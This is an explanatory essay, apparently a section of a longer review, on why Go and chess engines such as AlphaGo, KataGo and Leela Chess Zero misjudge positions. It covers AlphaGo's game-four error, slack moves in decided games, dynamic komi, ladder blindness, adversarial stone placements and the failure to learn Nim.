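This result raises the possibility that K10 did not lose the game by itself. If Black was still winning at move 83, the outcome-changing error came at move 83 or later, and K10 was only the first step towards it. Go Magic also describes a series of inaccurate moves. But the evidence is thin because it comes from one game by a small network. White also used the same network as Black, so it may have missed a win that depends on the kind of move Black overlooked. Hassabis, who had access to AlphaGo's own data, put the mistake at move 79.

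### Why the estimate stayed high for eight moves

Three months after the match, Aja Huang, the DeepMind programmer who had placed AlphaGo's stones on the board, discussed move 79 in a talk at Leiden University. A viewer of the video copied out Huang's slide in the forum thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed* (wineandgolover, 2016). The slide lists three possible causes: a horizon effect, because the answer was too deep in the tree; a weakness of the value network; and too few similar positions in the training set.

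The horizon effect fits the delay well. A Monte Carlo search has no fixed depth, but it follows any given line only so far. On this explanation, AlphaGo's search for move 85 did not reach the point where White's escape becomes obvious, but its search for move 87 did. Those searches started from positions six and eight plies after the one before move 79 (K10). If AlphaGo followed the fight to about the same depth on each turn, the decisive point lay seven or eight plies beyond the reach of the search that produced K10.

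More time would probably not have closed such a gap. The number of positions grows rapidly with each extra ply, so searching seven plies deeper can take many times as much computation. A contributor to the discussion with Solomon also argued that the position at move 79 was too unclear and too deep for longer thinking to help. The time chart shows that AlphaGo did think longer at move 87, when the damage was already done. This suggests that a sudden change in its estimate gave it extra time, while an unexpected move by the opponent apparently did not.

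A weak value network would also explain the delay, and the two causes work together, since a shallow search would have been enough if the network had evaluated the positions after K10 correctly. If it wrongly evaluated Lee's centre group as dead in nearly all of them, averaging over millions of positions would not have cancelled the errors, and AlphaGo would have had high confidence in a wrong estimate. The estimate would become accurate only once the fight had gone far enough for the network to evaluate the result correctly. A shortage of similar positions in training would explain the network's weakness there.

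David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, gave a similar explanation right after the game, in a statement that beSUCCESS published. He said that AlphaGo improves through self-play, which makes it hard to say where "holes in its knowledge" will occur, and that a strong player might be able to push it into one. NPR's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reports that the programmers said they were not good enough at Go to test the program's weaknesses themselves, which is one reason DeepMind had not found the hole.

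Silver's remark is compatible with every other account, so it doesn't show which is right. A hole might be a low prior for L10, a wrong value for the positions after K10, or both. Huang said that the latest version of AlphaGo played correctly after move 78, and the viewer who summarised his talk had the impression that the team had mostly just trained it more. More training improves both the priors and the values, so the fix doesn't identify the cause either. DeepMind later called persistent misjudgements of this kind "delusions" and claimed to have found a cure.

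The evidence suggests that AlphaGo went wrong in its analysis of the moves after the wedge. The 1 in 10,000 probability it gave the wedge explains why it did not expect the move and had little analysis ready. That probability does not explain why AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances stayed high through three more searches after the wedge was played, or why Leela Zero made the same choice with a million playouts. A value network that misjudged the fight explains both, probably together with low priors on the moves that would have exposed the error. To settle the question, someone would have to give the old AlphaGo the position after move 78, force it to search L10 and K10 equally, and see which move it rated higher.

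### What the commentators saw

A professional could recognise K10 as a mistake at the time, but most did not. On the American Go Association's broadcast, Kim Myungwan examined L10 and could not find a way to make the wedge work against it. The Korean broadcast left L10 out, and Solomon found that Gu Li and the Chinese champion Ke Jie had not looked at it either when they went over the move in their own broadcasts. An Younggil, who later posted the best line for Black, admitted that he had not seen L10 while watching. The British amateur found this odd, since L10 was the second reply he had thought of, but thinking of a move is much easier than showing that it works.

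Redmond had not expected the wedge, and he took AlphaGo's previous move as an attempt to keep things simple. Professionals therefore differ on whether K10 was a visible error, and a spectator following only the Korean commentary would have heard about Lee's brilliance but not about the reply Black missed. AlphaGo's play soon became baffling, and the commentators at first wondered whether its moves were mistakes or another strange strategy that would work.

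AlphaGo's error was harder to see because the public broadcast did not show the program's estimate of its winning chances. A strong player could judge that White was escaping, but only the DeepMind team could compare that judgement with AlphaGo's estimate of 70%. That estimate showed no sign of trouble until move 87, so catching the error as it happened would have required both the estimate and a professional's reading of the fight.

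*DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"* (Garlock, 2016) describes the commentaries on all five games that DeepMind released in September 2016. Fan Hui wrote the commentaries, which combine analysis by the top professionals Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang with the program's estimates during play.

In the final game, AlphaGo made an exchange at move 58 that let one of its groups die, and it looked like another blunder. *Game 5* (Fan, 2016) gives as evidence against a repeat of game four that AlphaGo's winning chance "had barely changed at all". This is weak evidence on its own, because by Hassabis's account the estimate did not collapse after K10 either. Fan's better reason was his own judgment that AlphaGo was not behind, since the dead stones still had uses elsewhere on the board. AlphaGo's estimate passed 70% ten moves later, and AlphaGo won the game.

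## Why do engines play strange moves once the game seems decided?

Engines play strange moves both when they are far ahead and when they are losing, but for different reasons. In a won position, the engine's objective barely distinguishes a good move from a wasteful one. In a lost position, the averaging in a Monte Carlo search can make a bad move look better than a sound one. After its estimate of its winning chances collapsed at move 87, AlphaGo played a string of moves that made no sense to the professionals watching.

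### Giving points away in a won Go game

The value networks of AlphaGo and Leela Zero learn only from who won each game, so a half-point win counts as much as a hundred-point win. If such an engine can choose between a move with a 99.2% chance of winning by half a point and a move with a 98.7% chance of winning by twenty points, it plays the first because that move is more likely to win.

David Wu remarks that strong human players do something similar in many strategy games, choosing simpler moves when ahead and looking for complications when behind. In the first game of the Lee Sedol match, An Younggil called AlphaGo's move 80 "slack". Anders Kierulf, who develops the Go program SmartGo, wondered in *Four More Games* whether AlphaGo had already calculated that it was winning and was removing the last sources of trouble in that area. He could only guess, because he didn't have AlphaGo's estimate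 of its winning chances.

Many slack moves don't even buy safety. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, explain why with a formula for the chance of winning as a function of the score. If the player to move expects to finish m points ahead and receives x bonus points, the chance of winning is

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(m + x)}}$$

where β is larger the more certain the final score is. Take β = 0.5. In an even game (m = 0), a move that throws away five points cuts the chance of winning from 50% to about 8%. For a player who leads by 20 points, the same waste cuts it from 99.995% to 99.945%. A difference of a twentieth of a percentage point disappears in the randomness of the search, and the engine picks more or less arbitrarily among moves that all win. Petr Baudiš (2011) had already blamed the poor play of Monte Carlo programs in lopsided positions on this low ratio of signal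 to noise.

Training makes this worse because the losing side usually resigns in Leela Zero's self-play games, so the network gets little practice playing on after the game is decided.

To measure how common slack moves are, Morandin and colleagues built their own engine, SAI, which can play for a larger margin. SAI and a very strong version of Leela Zero each played 200 games as White against the same weaker network on a 9-by-9 board. The researchers picked 20 wins by each engine at random, and two strong amateurs scored these 40 games without knowing which engine had won each one. Leela Zero won by an average of 6.3 points and SAI by 16.0. The judges found no wasteful moves by the winner in 18 of SAI's 20 wins but only 11 of Leela Zero's. However, Leela Zero won all 200 of its games, while SAI lost six.

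An engine that plays this way looks weaker than it is. When set to ignore points, SAI won an even game by only 2.5 points against Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur of professional strength. Morandin and colleagues found that it had been playing wasteful moves from move 20 onwards. It then beat him again after giving him two extra points, and again after giving him four, so the margin of the first game understated the difference in strength.

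Slack moves don't change the outcome by themselves, but they leave less room for a mistake elsewhere. If the engine has misjudged a group on the other side of the board, it may need the points it gave away. Even a one-point error in the komi can be enough. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go*, point out that programmers often used value networks trained with a komi of 7.5 in games where the komi was 6.5. The result rarely depends on that one point, but it did when DeepZenGo lost to Mi Yuting, one of the world's top players.

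### Leela Chess Zero's long endings

A chess engine can take longer than necessary to win and give up pieces needlessly. Leela Chess Zero's value output predicts the result of the game, so it gives a checkmate in seven moves the same value as a checkmate in sixty. In the forum thread *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* (2018), Oliver Brausch, who wrote the chess engine OliThink, gave the example of a game he ran on his own computer in May 2020. Leela beat Stockfish 11, and Brausch considered the game won from move 40.

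By move 128 Leela had a knight and a pawn one step from promotion against a bare king. Stockfish's output at that point showed that Leela could force checkmate in seven moves. Leela moved its king and knight around for six moves, then promoted the pawn to a rook instead of a queen. Eight moves later it let the black king take the knight. A king and rook can always force checkmate against a bare king within 16 moves, but Leela took 49, one move before the fifty-move rule allows a draw.

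The scores in Brausch's record suggest why Leela finally started making progress. Just after it lost the knight, Leela rated its advantage at about 70 pawns. Forty moves later, with the draw ten moves away, its score had fallen to about 7. Until then every sensible move had won, but now some moves led to a draw, so the search could distinguish good moves from bad ones. Three moves later Leela's score jumped to its maximum, and it delivered mate soon afterwards.

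Tablebases can produce a similar effect. The Syzygy tablebases, which most engines use, record whether a position is won and how many plies remain until the next capture or pawn move, but not the distance to checkmate. An engine that keeps reducing this count is certain to win before the fifty-move rule allows a draw, because the rule's own count restarts after every capture or pawn move. But the opponent's captures restart it too. If White has a queen and a knight against a bare king and can force Black to take the knight, giving up the knight is quick progress by this measure. It looks like a blunder to a person, although the queen still wins easily.

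In later posts in *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* (2020), one forum member argued that Leela's wandering would be less noticeable with older tablebases that store the distance to mate. Another recalled that Komodo's developers had blamed similar behaviour in their Monte Carlo version on the combination of tree search and Syzygy tables. These are users' opinions, and Brausch did not say whether his Leela had tablebases.

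Aimless play can turn into a real error when the win depends on a particular plan. In a 2018 tournament game against the engine Pedone, Leela reached an ending with a rook and a pawn against a bishop, a draw according to the tablebases. One forum member thought Leela could have won a few moves earlier by not exchanging pieces. If so, the exchange turned a win into a draw, but nobody in the thread proved that the earlier position was won. Some users avoid the problem by letting Stockfish take over, and a post in *Leela and the curse of not finishing a won match* mentions programs that switch from Leela to Stockfish at a set point in the game.

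### Threats that the opponent can refute

A losing engine also gains little by limiting its margin of defeat. When its chance of winning is 0.1%, falling from ten points behind to forty barely lowers that chance. But an engine that still has some chance can also go wrong because a Monte Carlo search values a move by the average of the positions examined after it, including those in which the opponent replied badly.

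Suppose the engine can play a quiet move that gives it an 8% chance of winning, or make a threat that the opponent can refute. If the opponent answers the threat correctly, the engine's chance drops to 5%, because the exchange has cost it something. If the opponent ignores it, the chance rises to 60%. Any decent opponent will answer, so the threat is worth 5% and the quiet move is better. Suppose, however, that the search has sent 90% of its visits after the threat to the correct answer and 10% to moves elsewhere:

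$$0.90 \times 5\% + 0.10 \times 60\% = 10.5\%$$

The threat now looks better than the quiet move. With a split of 99 to 1, the average falls to about 5.6% and the quiet move looks better. The two moves break even when about one visit in 18 goes to the opponent's weaker reply. A minimax search would not make this mistake, since it counts only the opponent's best reply.

Kierulf, in *Wishful Thinking*, used this mechanism to explain AlphaGo's moves 87 and 161 in game four. Both were threats that Lee could easily refute, and they lost points or used up possibilities that AlphaGo might have needed later. Kierulf thought that AlphaGo could find the correct answer to each threat, but that its search kept trying other replies, which raised the average. He suggested using minimax when the only question is whether the opponent will answer. That would avoid the inflated average, but averaging also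 prevents a single misjudged position from deciding the choice of move, and this protection would be lost.

The timing supports his explanation. AlphaGo's play became baffling only once its estimate had fallen, and a long shot is unnecessary when the estimate is high. But averaging over one obvious reply can't be the whole explanation, because AlphaGo examined millions of positions per move. The rule that divides visits among moves soon gives a badly scoring reply only a small share. Suppose the policy network in the example rates both replies as equally likely. With KataGo's constant of 1.1, the reply that ignores the threat gets about 4 of the first 100 visits to the threat and about 50 of the first 10,000. Both shares are below one in 18, so even a modest search would reject the threat. A constant of 5 would raise the second figure to about 220 visits, which is still only 2%.

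Two things could have made the error last longer. First, refuting a threat may take several accurate moves in a row, and a search that hasn't followed the line to the end will overvalue the threat, much as it can overvalue delaying checks in chess. Second, as Wu and colleagues explain, the 2016 AlphaGo evaluated positions by giving equal weight to its value network and to a *rollout*, a very fast game that a cruder program plays from the position to the end. In a rollout, the opponent can overlook an answer that no strong player would miss. Running more rollouts from the same position does not help, because the crude program keeps making the same kind of oversight. AlphaZero and KataGo don't use rollouts, so this second cause should not affect them.

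A popular explanation at the time of the match was that AlphaGo was gambling. Since it had learned by playing against itself, it supposedly chose the moves most likely to work against a player like itself, and those happened to look silly against Lee. But moves like 87 would also hurt against a copy of AlphaGo, which would find the refutation just as Lee did. This is a good objection to the idea of a sensible gamble, but not to Kierulf's explanation, which is that AlphaGo's estimate was wrong. The 10.5% in the example is a by-product of how the search happened to spend its visits. It is not the engine's chance against a copy, or against anyone else who reliably answers threats, and it does not predict how often an opponent will slip.

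Kierulf did not have AlphaGo's search data. A direct test would compare AlphaGo's estimate when it made each threat with its estimate after Lee's answer. If averaging caused the threats, the estimate should have dropped each time. The flat curve explains move 161 equally well, since AlphaGo resigned only nineteen moves later and may by then have rated every move as almost hopeless.

If AlphaGo was already lost by move 87, these moves did not change the result under correct play, but they still reduced its chances of winning. A player who is behind wins only if the opponent makes a mistake, and AlphaGo was using up the complications that might have led Lee to make one.

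### Making the margin count

Training the engine to maximise its score instead of its chance of winning is the obvious remedy, but it makes the engine play worse. For example, a move that wins by 100 points 40% of the time and otherwise loses by one has an average score of more than 39 points. An engine that maximises the score would prefer that move to a certain win by half a point. Training on the score also tends to be unstable, according to Morandin and colleagues, because a single point can change the winner. Programmers have therefore looked for ways to reward points while keeping winning as the main goal.

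The oldest of these methods is *dynamic komi*, which Baudiš studied in 2011. The program searches with a komi different from the real one, so that the game looks closer than it is. An engine that is 20 points ahead might search as if it had to give its opponent 15 more, and wasting five points would then matter again. An engine that is behind searches as if it had extra points, so it plays to keep the loss small and stays within reach if the opponent makes a mistake.

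Wu and colleagues describe two ways to adjust the komi. One changes it by a fraction of the expected final score, using a larger fraction early in the game, when estimates are less reliable. The other changes it a point at a time to keep the estimated chance of winning within a chosen range, such as 45% to 50%. Kierulf used komi adjustment in SmartGo but thought it wouldn't work well for AlphaGo, whose value network estimated who was ahead but not by how much.

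Wu and colleagues solved that problem with a network that gives a separate winning chance for each of 41 komi values. They tested it in handicap games, in which the weaker side starts with extra stones, so their program began each game behind. The table shows how often it won against a baseline program.

| Handicap stones given | Won without dynamic komi | Won with dynamic komi |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 80.0% |
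| 2 | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| 3 | 30.4% | 41.6% |
| 4 | 10.8% | 18.4% |

Dynamic komi helped at every handicap, although the start of the game was harder each time. With four stones, the program won 70% more often than without it. This is good evidence that engines play below their strength when they are behind, and that this is partly due to the objective they follow.

SAI's network predicts the two quantities in the formula above, m and β, which give a curve of the chance of winning at every possible komi. To train it, Morandin and colleagues started some self-play games from the middle of earlier ones and reset the komi to make the position even. The engine can then rate a move by its average chance of winning over a range of imaginary handicaps. The group's earlier paper, *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018), calls the setting that controls this range "common sense".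 At zero, the engine considers only its chance of winning the actual game. At one, the range extends up to a handicap that would make the game look even.

Playing for points makes an engine weaker against an equal opponent. Three SAI networks won 30.0% of their games as Black against identical copies when they played only to win. With the points setting at one throughout the game, they won 11.5%. When they switched it on only after their estimated chance of winning passed 50%, they won 29.3%, and their average winning margin rose by 4.5 points. As White, the side the komi favoured, their win rate fell from 69.2% to 60.8% with the same switch. That drop may be a real effect, although the three networks differed from one another by more than that. The results suggest that slack moves make a win slightly safer, but that an engine can avoid many of them with little loss of strength by playing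 for points only when it is ahead.

The setting also helped two of the three networks win more often from nearly hopeless starts against a much weaker network. They had been winning under 5% of such games, but won 12.0% and 22.5% with the setting at one half. The third network did no better. In less extreme positions, the effect was inconsistent.

**KataGo's score term.** KataGo adds a small bonus for points to the usual value of winning or losing. If x is the final margin on a 19-by-19 board, the search maximises the expected value of

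$$\pm 1 + 0.4 \cdot \frac{2}{\pi} \arctan\left(\frac{x - x_0}{19}\right)$$

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. x₀ is the margin that the network predicts at the start of each search, so each point changes the bonus most near the expected result. The curve flattens further away, which stops the engine from chasing unlikely huge wins.

When KataGo expects to win by 20 points, a move that wastes five of them lowers its evaluation by about 0.066 on this scale, as much as losing 3.3 percentage points of winning chance. KataGo therefore makes the opposite choice between half a point at 99.2% and twenty points at 98.7%, taking the twenty points. The safer move would gain 0.01 from the higher chance of winning but lose about 0.2 from the smaller margin.

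Wu introduced the term to make KataGo more useful for handicap games and for analysing human games, where a user wants to know which endgame move is best even if every move wins. The term also makes the end of a decided game useful for training, because KataGo plays its self-play games to the end without resigning, and the score still rewards good moves once the winner is clear. Wu did not measure how much the term itself reduces slack play, but he found that training the network to predict the score and the owner of each point helps. Without those predictions, KataGo needed about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength.

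Leela's developers addressed the chess version of the problem by adding an output that predicts how many plies remain in the game, as Haque and colleagues describe. This lets the engine prefer the quicker of two wins, which the value output alone cannot do. Haque and colleagues don't report how much this shortened Leela's won games.

### What a strange move tells an observer

An engine may play a strange move because it rates itself as winning, because it rates itself as losing, or because it has misjudged the position. Anyone who can see the engine's estimated chance of winning can often tell which by watching how the estimate changes after the opponent's best reply. If the engine is winning and plays a slack move, the estimate stays close to 100%, because the engine had already allowed for the lost points. If the engine is losing and makes a threat that doesn't work, the estimate starts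 low and should fall further once the opponent answers. If the engine has misjudged the position, a high estimate falls, though perhaps only several moves later, as AlphaGo's did after move 79.

Slack play and a misjudgement look the same until the engine's estimate falls. In both cases, an engine with a comfortable estimated lead plays a move that seems to give something away. An observer needs an independent check to tell them apart, because in a misjudgement the estimate itself is wrong. In a chess ending with few pieces, a tablebase provides that check. Leela's loss of a knight certainly did not change the outcome, because a king and rook still win. Late in a Go game, a strong player can count the territory and see whether the lead is larger than the points given up.

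Earlier in the game, no exact check can show whether a strange move is a mistake, and a commentator who cannot see the engine's estimate of the position has even less evidence. People have therefore read both too much and too little into odd moves, most famously one that Deep Blue played in 1997. KataGo is penalized for every point it gives up and AlphaGo was not, so a slack move is better evidence of a misjudgement when KataGo plays it.

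## Which simple things do engines get wrong when nobody is attacking them?

Some misjudgements recur so often that programmers have names for them. Wang and colleagues compiled a list for Go, mostly from discussions with David Wu, KataGo's author. Most of these errors occur in games where neither player is looking for a weakness, and a beginner would notice some of them at once.

### Ladders

A *ladder* is often the first tactic a Go player learns. The attacker reduces a defender's stone to one liberty. The defender extends to get two, the attacker fills one, and the defender must extend again. The chase runs diagonally across the board. If it reaches the edge or more of the attacker's stones, the defender loses the whole chain. If it reaches one of the defender's stones, the chain escapes, leaving the attacker with scattered stones and little gain. Each player has only one sensible move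 at every step, so a beginner can trace the path and see who wins.

Engines have trouble with ladders because the network has to connect a fight in one corner with a single stone in the opposite corner, and in most positions stones that far apart have little to do with each other. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor trained without human games, learned ladders much later than many other Go concepts.

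Search has trouble with ladders because they can be 50 moves long, and a Monte Carlo search needs at least 50 visits to reach the end of one that long. Suppose the policy network gives the right move a 90% probability at every step and the alternatives look about as good. Then only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of the visits to the ladder reach the end. The real share is higher because the search soon drops alternatives that lose stones. But the search has to repeat this work in every variation that contains the ladder, whereas a person works it out once and remembers the answer until someone plays near the ladder's path.

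Wang and colleagues report that the problem affects many engines. It is worst early in training and with little search, but it still occurs with thousands of visits per move. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's open-source version of AlphaZero, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that it nevertheless often mishandled ladders.

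Researchers have also looked for ladders inside the networks. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) tested how well a network's internal activity predicts the terms people use when they comment on a position. Of the four patterns it tried, ladders were by far the hardest to predict. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) collected 1,655,000 ladders from online games, in half of which the defender escapes. It froze the trained networks and added one small output to predict the result of each ladder, which works only if the network already represents the answer. The results agreed with earlier experience with ELF that programs of this kind do not fully recognise ladders.

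Wu dealt with ladders in KataGo by writing separate code to read them and give the result to the network as an extra input. When that input shows that a ladder fails, the engine spends less of its search on chasing it. But very occasionally the chase is the right move, because the forced moves along the way kill another group on the far side of the board. Lee Sedol once won a famous game this way.

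A forum post titled *KataGo Ladder Blindness* describes an exception to Wang and colleagues' claim that the ladder problem is solved in KataGo. In a game against Leela Zero, KataGo entered a variation that depended on a ladder that didn't work. The highest-rated KataGo network at the time still recommended the losing move after more than 500,000 playouts, although an older network had no difficulty with the position. One position can't establish how common such lapses are, but it shows that the extra input does not guarantee a correct decision.

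### Liberties, the Flying Dagger and mirror Go

Go engines sometimes overlook that a very large group is about to lose its last liberty. An intermediate player would count the liberties and notice immediately. A network can easily count the liberties of a small group, but those of a large group may be spread across the board, and the network has to add them up exactly. KataGo's network receives liberty counts computed by ordinary code as an additional input, which Wang and colleagues say mitigates the problem.

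The Flying Dagger, named after the Chinese professional Mi Yuting, is a sequence of opening moves in a corner. Some of its variations are extremely complicated, and a player who misses one unusual move in them ends up at a disadvantage. Nearly everyone would fail to notice the error. As with Leela's failure on Plaskett's puzzle, engines probably give the unusual move a low prior and few visits. Wu added a large collection of these variations to KataGo's training. Wang and colleagues reported that other engines still played some of them badly.

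In *mirror Go*, one player copies the other's moves on the opposite side of the board, which a spectator notices after a few moves. If White copies everything until the end and Black owns the centre point, Black has 181 points and White has 180 plus 7.5 komi, so White wins by 6.5. Black therefore has to break the symmetry at some point, but self-play doesn't normally include an opponent who copies. This usually does no harm, because a game is long and sooner or later a good ordinary move also breaks the symmetry. Mirror Go wins only the occasional game in which no such move comes up, and Wang and colleagues don't mention a patch for it.

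### AlphaGo's mistake in game five

In its last game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo, playing White, lost a group at move 58 to a well-known capturing sequence. The fight over the group, on the left side of the board, began around move 48. According to Fan, the game would have been decided immediately if the group had escaped, and many live commentators had already found a problem for Black.

During game 5, Hassabis wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo had made a bad mistake because "it didn't know a known tesuji", a Japanese word for a clever local move. A blogger's *Part 10 review of game 5 AlphaGo* (2016) identifies the tesuji as the *tombstone squeeze*, in which the attacker sacrifices two stones, then throws in another, leaving the opponent's group short of liberties. The blogger found the mistake incredible because the sequence is common in the human games AlphaGo first learned from, so a shortage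 of examples doesn't explain it. A search may undervalue the squeeze until it reaches the capture at the end, because the sequence begins by giving stones away. Only DeepMind has the data to check this.

People disagreed about how much the mistake mattered. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) quotes a professional who compared move 48 to the mistake in game four, but it also says that an early move that looked wrong may have been creative. After AlphaGo had won, Hassabis still described the play as the "initial big mistake," according to Fortune's *Google AI DeepMind wins final Go match* (2016). Fan did not think that the loss had put AlphaGo behind, since the dead stones made a large move at the bottom work that would have failed earlier. But he considered the exchange foolish for anyone seeking the best move, and he thought that AlphaGo might have missed a chance to win sooner.

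### A simple strategy that allows no slips

Wang and colleagues also built a position by hand that is trivial for a person but difficult for KataGo. Black has several separate columns of stones, and White has a large group on the right. If Black joins all the columns, they surround the white group and capture it. White can separate two neighbouring columns only by filling both of the empty points between them. Black can therefore win by connecting two columns whenever White plays between them, and otherwise connecting any other two. When KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40% of the games.

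Wang and colleagues suggest that the cause is the length of the task, since Black loses after a single missed reply. If Black has to make n replies and gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, Black gets them all right with probability pⁿ. A 60% win rate therefore corresponds to a p of about 0.95 over ten replies, or 0.975 over twenty. In an ordinary position, an engine that found the best move 95% of the time would be doing very well, and its other moves might lose a point or two.

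They compare this to the cliff-walking problem, a textbook exercise in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). A program has to cross a grid, and the shortest route runs along the edge of a cliff. If the program sometimes takes a random step and learns from its own walks, it ends up preferring a longer route away from the edge. KataGo's value network also learns from the results of KataGo's own games, so its estimates reflect its own future slips. The columns position has no safer route. The slips may even make further slips more likely, because KataGo wins only some of the time after a correct reply, so the advantage of that reply over a move elsewhere looks smaller.

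The position looks nothing like one from a real game, and an opponent might never be able to steer KataGo into it. It therefore shows a gap in what the engine has learned, but not that the gap makes it lose games.

### Two meaningless stones

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, searched for such gaps automatically. They took positions from real games and added either one stone or one of each colour, placing them inside territory that already belonged to one player so that the additions would be meaningless. They then looked for cases where the engine switched from a good move to a terrible one.

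To judge the positions without a human, they used KataGo with 800 visits as an examiner. Call the original position s, the altered one s′, the engine's move in the original a and its move in the altered position a′. V is the examiner's estimate of the winning chance, and Q is its estimate after a particular move. The main conditions were

$$|V(s)-V(s')| \le 0.1, \quad |Q(s',a)-V(s')| \le 0.1, \quad |Q(s',a')-V(s')| \ge 0.5$$

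The added stones must not change who is ahead, and the engine's original move must still be good. Its new move must be bad in the original position and must change the winning chance by at least 50 percentage points. In one example, Black can kill a group of white stones by playing E1. After stones are added at B19 and P1, in distant parts of the board, KataGo with 50 visits instead plays E11, which saves four of its own stones but gives up far more territory.

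When four strong engines used no search, the method found such a position in 92% to 97% of the games it tried, depending on the engine. The next table shows how KataGo did with more search on 19 games AlphaGo Zero played against itself. The last column counts a different error, an estimate of the winning chance that is wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

| Visits per move | Bad move found, one added stone | Bad move found, up to two added stones | Wrong estimate found, up to two added stones |
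|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% | 58% |

These percentages give the share of games in which the method found at least one bad case, and each game offers around 600,000 altered positions to try. At 50 visits the method tested KataGo on about 90,000 positions per game on average, so the errors are rare. The published rates stop at 50 visits, by which point they are already falling fast. Lan and colleagues reply that 50 visits are enough for the best engines to play at a superhuman level.

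Three amateurs, one of middling strength and two strong, looked at 100 examples to test whether people could recognise the errors. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of cases. They recognised every bad move that an engine without search had made, but only 70% of those made with search, because searching engines avoid the most blatant errors. The amateurs could see the engine's original, good move when they judged the new one, so the test shows that they could understand a mistake when given the alternative, but not that they, let alone a beginner, would have noticed it on their own.

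Lan and colleagues traced many of the errors to the engines' reliance on the last move played, which is part of the network's input. When they changed KataGo's input so that White's last move in the example was at E3, near the real fight, the network found E1 without any search. They then averaged the network's outputs for the same position with the moves listed in two different orders. This cut the attack's success rate against the network without search from 84% to 58% with one stone, and from 100% to 89% with two.

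This dependence supports an objection from Wang and colleagues. The altered history implies that the engine chose to waste a move on its previous turn, which a strong engine would not do. They add that an attacker who could force an opponent's moves could win more easily, for example by making the opponent resign. This is a good argument against treating these positions as a threat in real games, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't steer an engine into them. But the engine's choice is still an error, because a person could find E1 from the board alone, without knowing the earlier moves.

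The same method found errors in NoGo, a game in which capturing is illegal. NoGo has no human experts, so the researchers checked the errors with an older kind of program that had lost all 1,000 of its games against the engine. In half of the engine's self-play games, they found a position where the engine made a mistake that the older program could identify.

### Nim

The clearest example of a simple rule that engines fail to learn comes from Nim, a children's game with a complete solution. Two players take turns removing any number of counters from any one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

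You can find out who is winning in Nim by writing the heap sizes in binary and counting the 1s in each column. If every count is even, the player to move is losing. Otherwise that player can win by making them all even. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, for example, the winning move is to reduce the 9 to 2.

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
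| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Number of 1s** | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Three columns are odd. The only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of 9, leaving 2 (0010 in binary), which makes every column even.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim and gave it this position. Its policy network gave a 97.4% probability to taking eight counters, which loses. After more than four million simulations, the search had tried the winning move about nine times. The position is only one move from the starting position it trained on, which has heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The program confidently plays the correct first move from there, but an unusual first move by the opponent is enough to expose the error.

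The program got worse as the game grew. With five heaps, its value network eventually identified the winner in about 90% of positions. With six heaps the figure was a little over 60%, and with seven the network did about as well as a coin toss. The policy network was also close to random with seven heaps, and the program found none of the three winning moves in four million simulations from the starting position.

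Zhou and Riis blame *parity*, whether a count is odd or even. You can usually still judge who is ahead when part of a chess or Go board is covered, but covering one heap in Nim may leave you with no idea. A network therefore gets no reward for learning part of the rule, and the wrong moves in early self-play games add errors to the results it learns from.

They ran two controls. In the first, lookup tables replaced the networks in five-heap Nim, and the table for choosing moves became about twice as accurate as the policy network. In the second, each player could take counters only from their own heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, which doesn't require computing parity, and the same kind of network learned it within ten rounds of training. These results support their diagnosis, but both controls used only the small game and a small network, and they leave open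 whether some AlphaZero-style program could master Nim. Unlike KataGo, their program is not superhuman, since anyone who knows the rule would beat it.

Leela Chess Zero has milder trouble of the same kind. In a chess position that copied a small game of Nim, its policy network gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4% and the winning one 20.7%, though the search corrected this after three positions. Leela also tends to misjudge positions in which having to move is a disadvantage, which are common in chess endings. In a game against Stockfish 12, it examined more than a million positions without finding a forced checkmate in five moves. An alpha-beta engine would normally find such a checkmate almost instantly.

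A follow-up, *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (2024), describes ways around the problem, one of which is to give the network the recent history as well as the current position. If every column was even before the opponent moved, comparing the old and new sizes of the one heap that changed shows which columns are now odd, so the network doesn't have to add up the other heaps. The interactive page *NIM* illustrates this with a network that receives one position and stays near chance, and another that also receives the previous position and can learn to undo the imbalance.

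This shortcut lets a player who is already winning keep winning. It doesn't help if the columns were odd before the opponent moved, so a network could play perfectly from the start and still misjudge positions reached another way. KataGo's reliance on the last move in Lan and colleagues' examples may have a similar cause, since the last move is usually a good clue to where the next move belongs.

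### Distance, exact counting and rare shapes

Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a post about KataGo's training, says superhuman engines are known to be weak even in ordinary games when fights are large and span long distances, and in certain unusual shapes. Humans can sometimes do better in these positions. Its main example is problem 120 from the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a famous collection of Go problems. Earlier engines missed many of the key moves almost completely because the shapes were so unusual and the fights required such precise play.

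Rarity explains some of these errors. Self-play seldom includes the deepest variations of the Flying Dagger or an opponent who copies every move, and Wu could correct the first by supplying examples. But ladders and the tombstone squeeze come up all the time, so rarity cannot explain all of the errors.

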